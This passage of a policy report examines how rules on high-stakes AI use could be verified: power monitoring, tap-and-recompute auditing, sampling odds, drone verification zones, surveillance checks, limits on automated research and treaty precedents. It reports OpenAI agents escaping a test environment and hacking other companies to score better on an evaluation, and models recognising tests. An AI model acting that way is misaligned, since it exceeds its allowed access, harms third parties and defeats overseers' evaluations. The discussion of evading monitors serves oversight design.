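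Power readings are worse at showing how much work a chip did. Some calculations use far less energy than others, so the same energy use can reflect a little work or a lot. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss on an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip. In the worst case, the meter could miss 116% of the work the chip could have done in its declared mode, which makes it almost useless on its own. The figure falls to about 6% if the inspector can also repeat the declared work under the same conditions and the agreement adds other restrictions, which is a good reason to combine meters with recomputation.

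An inspector might prefer to measure a whole building's power use with one meter rather than install thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rise and fall in power, about once a second, that occurs as large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise at least roughly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result. All the power data came from a simulation, so these figures may change considerably in a real building.

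Power measurement can show only what kind of workload the chips ran. It could help verify a ban on training large models, but it would reveal nothing about the second team unless the team used the chips while the agency claimed they were idle.

### One request, from capture to disclosure

Cankaya's *System Overview* combines several of these methods. He designed the system for rival states, but this example applies it to one request at the agency, assuming that the agency runs the model on its own machines and a regulator has installed the taps. At 09:20 on 4 March, analyst 22 asks the model to summarise an organiser's messages and cites fraud case 315.

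1. **Capture.** The request travels to the model's servers through a fibre with a splitter in it. The tap doesn't identify it as a request. It hashes the passing data piece by piece, and does the same with the answer on its way out.
2. **Commitment.** The tap signs each hash and sends it to the regulator. The agency stores the data and recomputes the hashes, to be sure that the tap is sending nothing more.
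3. **Declaration.** The agency adds a list of what the data contains, for example that a certain stretch is request 228 and the model's answer to it. It also records the model version and the other details needed for recomputation. The regulator doesn't have to believe any of this yet.
4. **Challenge.** In May, the regulator picks some of the hashes at random, and request 228 is among them. The agency must load the stored data into an auditing room, a few isolated computers in its own building. If it can't produce the data, or if the hash differs, the check has failed.
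5. **Recomputation.** The regulator and the agency each have computers there that they trust. Both sides' computers run the model on the request and compare the result with the recorded answer. The fast machines that do the heavy work never receive the recorded answer, so they can't simply copy it.
6. **Screening.** Software that both sides have approved checks whether the model was on the permitted list and whether the request falls into a forbidden category.
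7. **Disclosure.** The regulator receives a short message in a format agreed in advance, such as "answer reproduced, model permitted, no forbidden use found". The agency's equipment relays it, to remove anything hidden in its timing, and a splitter lets the regulator check that the agency has not changed the words.

The organiser's name never leaves the building, which is the design's great attraction. The regulator could check thousands of requests without reading one.

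The agency also can't know how good future screening software will be. If the agency has to keep the data for five years, a request that passes in May could fail when the regulator runs a better program in 2030.

But request 228 would probably pass, because it looks exactly like a request from a fraud inquiry. All seven steps could work perfectly and correctly report that the permitted model had produced the recorded answer. To catch analyst 22, the screening software would need case file 315, which might show that the case concerns somebody else. The regulator could require the agency to commit to its case files in the same way and load the relevant one into the auditing room, but even that would not expose a case opened as a pretext.

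Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to defend against is secretly using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, and the design does not specify what the screening software should look for. The design also needs guards, cameras and inspections to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps, and it cannot detect undeclared data centres.

### How many records to check

The design checks random samples, so its strength depends on a simple sum. If a share p of all records violates a rule and an inspector checks k records, the chance of picking at least one violation is

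1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records violate a rule and the inspector checks 3,000 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 checks are about as informative for a company with billions of requests as for one with a million.

If the inspector recognises only a share r of the violations she sees, p becomes r × p. If r is one in ten, her chance of recognising at least one violation falls to 1 − 0.9999^3000, or about 26%. She would need about 30,000 checks to bring it back to 95%.

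| Violations | She recognises all of them | She recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of a very large number of records | 95% | 26% |
| The second team's 50 among the agency's 100,000 monthly prompts | 78% | 14% |
| 50 among ten billion | About 1 in 67,000 | About 1 in 670,000 |

As the last row shows, a small percentage can still be a large number of records. An inspector who samples 3,000 of a large company's records and finds no violations has good reason to believe that less than 0.1% of the records are in violation, but 0.1% of ten billion is ten million. That may be acceptable if the rule concerns mass use of an unapproved model, but it gives little assurance if 50 requests are enough to compile a watch list.

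Exact recomputation has brought r close to 1 for one kind of violation, a false record of what the machine did. Purpose is harder to verify, because a request for political surveillance can be truthfully recorded and exactly reproducible. In that case, r depends on whether anything in the record reveals the request's purpose.

Repeating the check helps only if the inspector's failures are random. If she misses nine violations in ten by chance, ten separate samples of 3,000 requests will restore her chance of detecting a violation to about 95%. But if she misses them because analysts word them like fraud inquiries, r is zero for those requests, and more sampling won't find them.

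### When checking deters

Cankaya borrows the idea of a *covert adversary* from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. This is someone who will cheat if it pays but badly wants to avoid being caught. Such a party has a reason to comply when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

With a 95% chance of detection, the loss from being caught only has to be slightly larger than the gain from the violation to deter it. At 26%, the loss has to be almost four times the gain. A 26% chance might still deter an agency that would face a public scandal, but a state that expects a decisive military advantage may be willing to risk a far greater loss.

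Deterrence depends on the chance that cheating is detected and leads to consequences, which is lower than the chance of a mismatch. A hash can fail to match because someone cheated or because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, and a cheater will claim it was the particle. If inspectors can prove cheating in only half of the cases they detect, the 26% becomes 13%, and the penalty has to be nearly eight times the gain. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure how often equipment fails without any cheating before they rely on it, and to agree on an investigation procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

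The condition also fails for an operator that doesn't mind being caught. If the agency's lawyers had persuaded themselves that watching the organisers was legal, the second team might have no reason to hide its requests. The requests would then be easy to detect, but detection wouldn't deter the team.

### Working parts and missing parts

No complete system of this kind is in operation. The table gives the state of its components in late 2026.

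| Component | State |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Ready to use |
| Enclaves with attestation | On the market, though not in a form that rival states would trust |
| Optical splitters and ordinary traffic recorders | On the market |
| Exact recomputation of a model's answers | Working prototype for some NVIDIA chips and models |
| Spot checks inside enclaves; lightweight proofs | Research prototypes |
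| Power measurement on one chip | Laboratory prototype |
| Power measurement for a whole data centre | Simulation |
| The gateway that hashes and cleans all traffic | Design, with a slow software simulation |
| The auditing room; Cankaya's system as a whole | Design |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, judged that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Later results make this forecast more credible because they address exact recomputation, which was one of the main technical doubts. But most of the work is still papers by small teams, and *If you can't trust then verify* stresses, at Cankaya's request, that his system is a proposal with many pieces that need extensive work.

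A state that wanted to start checking now would have to rely mainly on people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, although inspectors can't be everywhere at once. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new equipment either, and they can reveal what a system is used for, which the hardware can't.

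## Which limits on high-stakes uses could be checked

Whether interviews, inspections and hardware could together support an agreement depends on what the agreement limits. Five rules show how much the answer varies:

- A human decides whether to launch nuclear weapons.
- No weapon selects and attacks people without human approval.
- No government uses AI for mass surveillance of its own population.
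- AI may automate AI research only up to an agreed ceiling.
- Companies put only evaluated models into service.

The rule on evaluated models is the easiest to check because it concerns which model is running, not the purpose it is used for. Inspectors could check a ceiling on automated research at companies that cooperate, but they could miss a secret laboratory. Checking the surveillance rule would require domestic inspectors with access to secret files. The two military rules would be the hardest for rival states to check.

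### Checking whether AI can reach the trigger

To prove that a military drone never fires on its own, an inspector would seem to need all its software, in case a hidden program controls the weapon. Few armies would hand that over, and she might not understand it anyway, because AI systems learn much of their behaviour from data. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for the Georgetown University think tank CSET, suggests inspecting much less. Inspectors would check only that AI cannot control the function that a rule reserves for people. For the drone, this would work as follows:

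1. The parties agree which part of the drone carries out the regulated function, here the release of weapons. This part becomes a *verification zone*, which inspectors may open.
2. The parts that the owner wants to keep secret, such as the operating system, become *quarantine zones*. Inspectors never look inside them and assume that they contain AI.
3. The inspector examines the verification zone for AI and traces where its commands come from.
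4. If a command to fire can come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails. If such commands can come only from a human operator, through parts that she has also inspected, it passes.

Builders could make the tracing easier by sending all commands through a *checkpoint*, a short program that accepts some and blocks others. It might let navigation software pass on a target's coordinates but accept the order to fire only from the operator's console. The inspector would keep a hash of the code so that she could detect changes on a later visit. She could also look for AI chips as a quick first test, though Mittelsteadt concedes that a small drone may run AI on an ordinary processor.

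Separating the AI from a weapon's firing controls avoids much of the difficulty of proving that AI isn't used, since the AI can still do anything except fire. But the parts of existing weapons are often too interconnected to separate this way, so armies would probably have to redesign the weapons.

### The decision to launch

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not arrange any way to check that either country does so.

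In principle, verification zones suit the rule well, because launching is a single function. An inspector could trace every route by which a valid order reaches a missile and confirm that a person has to act. But that person may be relying on AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a planned US command network in which AI would sort incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. One of the plan's five priorities is to bring nuclear command and communications into the network. The sorting software would probably be in a quarantine zone, where no inspector would look.

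In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly doubted a computer's report of five incoming American missiles. Verification zones could confirm that an order still needs a human, but not that this person would have enough time and independent information to doubt the computer.

The inspection would also produce a map of how launch orders travel, which an enemy could use to block them. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders also has a reason to keep a second route secret. From the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Its designers later said that officers in a bunker would still have made the final decision. The public outside the Soviet Union learned of Perimeter only after the Cold War, and an inspector who had checked the ordinary route would have missed it.

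Rival states are therefore unlikely to verify this rule, but they could exchange descriptions of their safeguards, which diplomats call a *confidence-building measure*. Each state also has its own reason to comply, because no leader gains from software that could start a nuclear war by mistake. Its own inspectors could use Mittelsteadt's method in secret to check compliance.

### Weapons that choose their targets

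Mittelsteadt's drone inspection addresses this rule more directly, but it establishes only who gives the order to fire. Suppose the drone's AI picks out thirty people and sends their coordinates through the checkpoint, and the operator approves all thirty within a minute. The drone would pass the inspection even though its AI had selected every target. If the checkpoint also recorded when each target appeared on the operator's screen and when he approved it, an investigator could at least see that he spent two seconds on each.

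A checkpoint also can't show whether a command came from a person or a program. It accepts commands that carry the operator's digital key, and an army could give that key to a script that approves everything. To rule this out, inspectors would have to include the console in the verification zone.

A bigger problem is that an army could pass every inspection in peacetime, then load thousands of drones with software that lets them attack without an operator's approval on the first night of a war. It would have a reason to do this, because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs approval then can't attack. The enemy might learn of the change only from wreckage, or from drones that kept hitting people while their radio links were jammed.

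*Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" extent today. It forecasts that five years of serious effort would improve this only to "limited", well below its forecast for data centres.

### Mass surveillance at home

A rival government is poorly suited to checking compliance with the surveillance rule. It is harmed little when another state spies on its own citizens, and its inspectors would have to see those citizens' data. Domestic bodies such as inspectors general, courts and parliamentary committees would have to do the checking. They would need to know whose data an agency analyses, how many people are covered, what legal authority the agency has and what officials do with the results.

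A ban on mass surveillance is easier to check than a ban on all political surveillance because it depends on scale. A law could define mass surveillance as, say, analysing the messages of more than 10,000 people without individual warrants. Inspectors could then look for large databases and purchases from data brokers. The second team in the running example watches only a few hundred organisers, so an inspector has to investigate its motives.

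Outsiders would be less likely to detect an agency using AI to read people's messages by looking for large amounts of computing. Suppose the agency's model reads 10,000 tokens of messages a day, or roughly 7,500 words, from each of a million people. If each chip handles 2,000 tokens a second, the agency needs about 58 chips, which would fit in eight ordinary AI servers.

Even a court can take years to discover a breach. From 2006, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, provided it searched them only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. According to a declassified court order from March 2009, the agency had been automatically comparing new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had the required approval. The court learned this from the Justice Department almost three years after first authorising the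 collection.

An agency that wanted to deceive its inspectors could split a mass programme into many that look targeted. It could also buy a contractor's conclusions instead of the raw data, or run a downloaded model on servers the inspectors don't know about.

### The calls to pace AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. In the extreme case, called full *recursive self-improvement*, a model would build its successor without human involvement, and the successor would do the same.

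On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools were meant for slowing down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

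OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei gave two reasons to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), this incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He called the evaluators the key step for making any commitment verifiable.

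Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines legislation and proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, in which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. He prefers this to a pause, which he still considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself. It has also postponed the main training run of its next model from November until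 at least January, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules in their own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. By contrast, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that even 14-day waits for six more generations of models would give humanity only 84 extra days before it lost control.

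Karpf's question matters for verification whatever Amodei's motives are, because Anthropic can still withdraw its evaluators' access. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for such preparation even though it is unclear how much automated research will speed up AI or how severe the risks are.

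### What a research ceiling would measure

A rule could cap how much AI speeds up research, for example at twice the earlier pace. METR's wide margin of error at Anthropic suggests this cap would be very hard to enforce, since a company could be well above or below it and no one could tell.

A waiting period is easier to check. An inspector needs the date training ended, a record of which model staff and automated agents used afterwards, and the purpose of each use. The purpose is again difficult to check, because Anthropic still lets its new models do safety and security work during the wait. If a new model speeds up the code for a safety experiment, engineers may be able to use that code to train its successor.

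The postponement of the training run is even easier to verify. A run that size would use a large number of chips for weeks, so evaluators on site would probably notice it, and outsiders might detect it from power measurements.

### Scher's catalogue

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the most detailed list of ways to check limits on AI research. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes 28 mechanisms for verifying an international halt that would ban some research outright, whether people or AI did it. He leaves open which research to ban. Most of the mechanisms could also help check a limit on how much of the research AI does.

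| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of research code, resident auditors, registration of research plans, signed statements from several employees |
| Declared chips | 5 | Classifiers on prompts and answers, review of training code, lists of approved models |
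| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of models that can do AI research |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at finding secret projects. One way to encourage whistleblowers is to pay them. A US programme for reporting financial fraud gives them 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks. An AI could read a company's code and experiment records and tell inspectors only whether it found forbidden research. The inspectors would need to know that it had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

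One of his best ideas is to inspect large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A small secret laboratory might invent a better way to train models, but to benefit fully from it, the laboratory would need thousands of chips, most of which would be under observation. Inspectors who found an unknown method in the training code could ask where it came from, even if they had missed the original research. This would not work if the secret project had enough unobserved chips of its own.

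Automating AI research would weaken Scher's preferred evidence. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and any of them who joined a secret project might report it. If AI does the research, the project would need computing power but hardly any people, so there may be nobody to report it. However, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Software that records everything a researcher does on a work computer could clearly be misused in these ways.

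### Only evaluated models in service

To check this rule, an inspector must establish that someone evaluated a model, that the company is running that model, and that it isn't also running another. Attestation and recomputation could confirm that the company is running the evaluated model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the evaluation itself in an enclave, although they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state.

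A company could cheat by switching models after the evaluation or by serving some customers from an undeclared data centre. Even if it complies, the evaluation itself could be weak. Amodei has called for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's proposed framework, finds that most of the necessary measurement methods, thresholds and assessors don't exist yet. Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Inspectors may therefore be able to prove that a model passed its evaluation long before anyone knows how well the evaluation measures risk.

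The table compares the five rules.

| Rule | What inspectors must observe | Where, and who could look | How a violator could hide it | Most useful evidence | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Whether every launch route needs a person who can question the software | Command posts and launch sites; the state's own inspectors | A secret second route | Verification zones, exchanged descriptions | Reassurance, but not verification by rivals |
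| No attacks on people without approval | Who selects and who approves each target | The weapon and its console; treaty inspectors | New software after the inspection; a script that approves everything | Verification zones, approval times, wreckage | Poor |
| No mass domestic surveillance | Whose data, how many people, what authority | Agency databases; domestic courts and inspectors | Splitting up the programme; using contractors | Case files, purchase records, whistleblowers | Fair within a country, if inspectors are independent |
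| Ceiling on automated AI research | Which model did which research, and when | AI companies; resident auditors or foreign inspectors | A secret laboratory; labelling the work as safety research | Internal logs, training code, whistleblowers | Fair for declared companies |
| Only evaluated models in service | Whether the running model is the evaluated one | Data centres; regulators or foreign inspectors | Switching models; undeclared servers | Hashes, attestation, recomputation | Good for declared data centres, after several years' work |

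### Sites and models that nobody declared

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and small ones can be enough for research. He cites a study which found that around half of the new methods in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had required less computing capacity than eight NVIDIA H100 chips provide. Eight H100s fit in one server, which draws about as much power as an electric shower. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

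Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for buildings, because only a few companies make them. Inspectors would count the chips as they leave the factory and check that they stay where their owners declared them. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can't account for 1%. The missing 10,000 could supply 1,250 laboratories with eight chips each. Some may have broken, but a state could also report working chips as scrap.

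Tracking chips limits the size of a secret project but doesn't rule one out. This limit is useful because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and researchers need more chips to find out which ones. It would be less useful if developers learned to train one large model across many small sites.

Chip tracking can't detect small models that run on local machines. Anyone can download a capable model and run it on ordinary hardware, and nobody can recall the copies. A police force could use one to summarise messages, and an army could put one in a drone. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's parameters inside a secure, closely monitored data centre. This could work for models that companies keep secret, but it is too late for those already published. A realistic rule on evaluated models would apply to companies that offer a service rather than to everyone who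 runs a copy.

Inspectors who find every machine may still miss some of the uses. A translation model can serve both a ministry's diplomats and its censors, and a camera drone that searches for lost hikers can also search for soldiers. The owner could truthfully declare that the system exists and where it is, but leave out the second purpose. Removing such systems isn't an option, because their permitted uses are valuable.

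### Does inspection give away too much?

*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a conflict between transparency and security as the central political obstacle to some agreements. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. To be confident that a rival is following a rule, a state must see in detail what the rival's system does.
2. For weapons, intelligence work and the most advanced models, those details would help an enemy defeat or copy the system.
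3. Inspectors' governments can use whatever the inspectors learn.
4. The resulting harm outweighs the benefit of knowing that the rival complies.

If all four are true, a sensible government will refuse any inspection thorough enough to work. The United States used similar reasoning in 2001, when it rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectorate. The United States argued that the protocol would put national security and business secrets at risk without catching cheats.

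Arms controllers have answered the first premise with *managed access*, which lets an inspector check one fact while the host hides the rest. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit a chemical test to showing whether a banned substance is present. Another example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. As Fujimoto and Benz describe, inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without having to open the missile.

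Sampling reduces what inspectors can learn and pass on to their governments, which weakens the third premise. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, which the host had covered to conceal their design. The host did not know in advance which one they would choose, so cheating on any of them risked detection. Cankaya's auditing room would apply both concealment and unpredictable selection to AI records.

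Fujimoto and Benz point out that these treaties relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could validate, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. That is true of behaviour, but both sides can use a hash to check a model's identity. The security argument is therefore fairly weak against the rule on evaluated models, but much stronger against the weapons rule, because an inspector who traces how approval reaches a drone also learns which signal to jam.

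### How much certainty past treaties required

The fourth premise depends on how much certainty a state needs, and states have accepted less than proof in past treaties. Mittelsteadt cites the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who considered verification effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Under New START, Russia might have hidden a few extra warheads, but they would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of about 1,500 deployed warheads each. A larger violation would have taken time and left more for satellites and inspectors to find.

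Some AI rules pass Nitze's test more easily than others. Drones can change from compliant to forbidden overnight, which leaves the other side almost no time to respond. The other side might discover a hidden launch route only in a nuclear war. By contrast, a company that ignored a 60-day waiting period would initially gain a head start of at most 60 days, and monthly checks of its records could reveal the violation partway through. That might be adequate today, but not if AI began to improve itself so quickly that two months gave one company or state a decisive lead.

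A person whose messages an agency reads needs to find out in time to challenge the decision about her, so military significance is the wrong standard for domestic surveillance. The NSA's improper searches took three years to uncover, which would be far too long.

A treaty can also give inspectors strong rights that nobody uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, and the host can't refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever requested one, even though inspectors repeatedly found gaps in Syria's declaration after it joined in 2013. Governments may avoid these requests because they amount to public accusations. New START's inspections were routine, so neither side had to accuse the other before visiting, but they stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and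 the treaty expired in February 2026.
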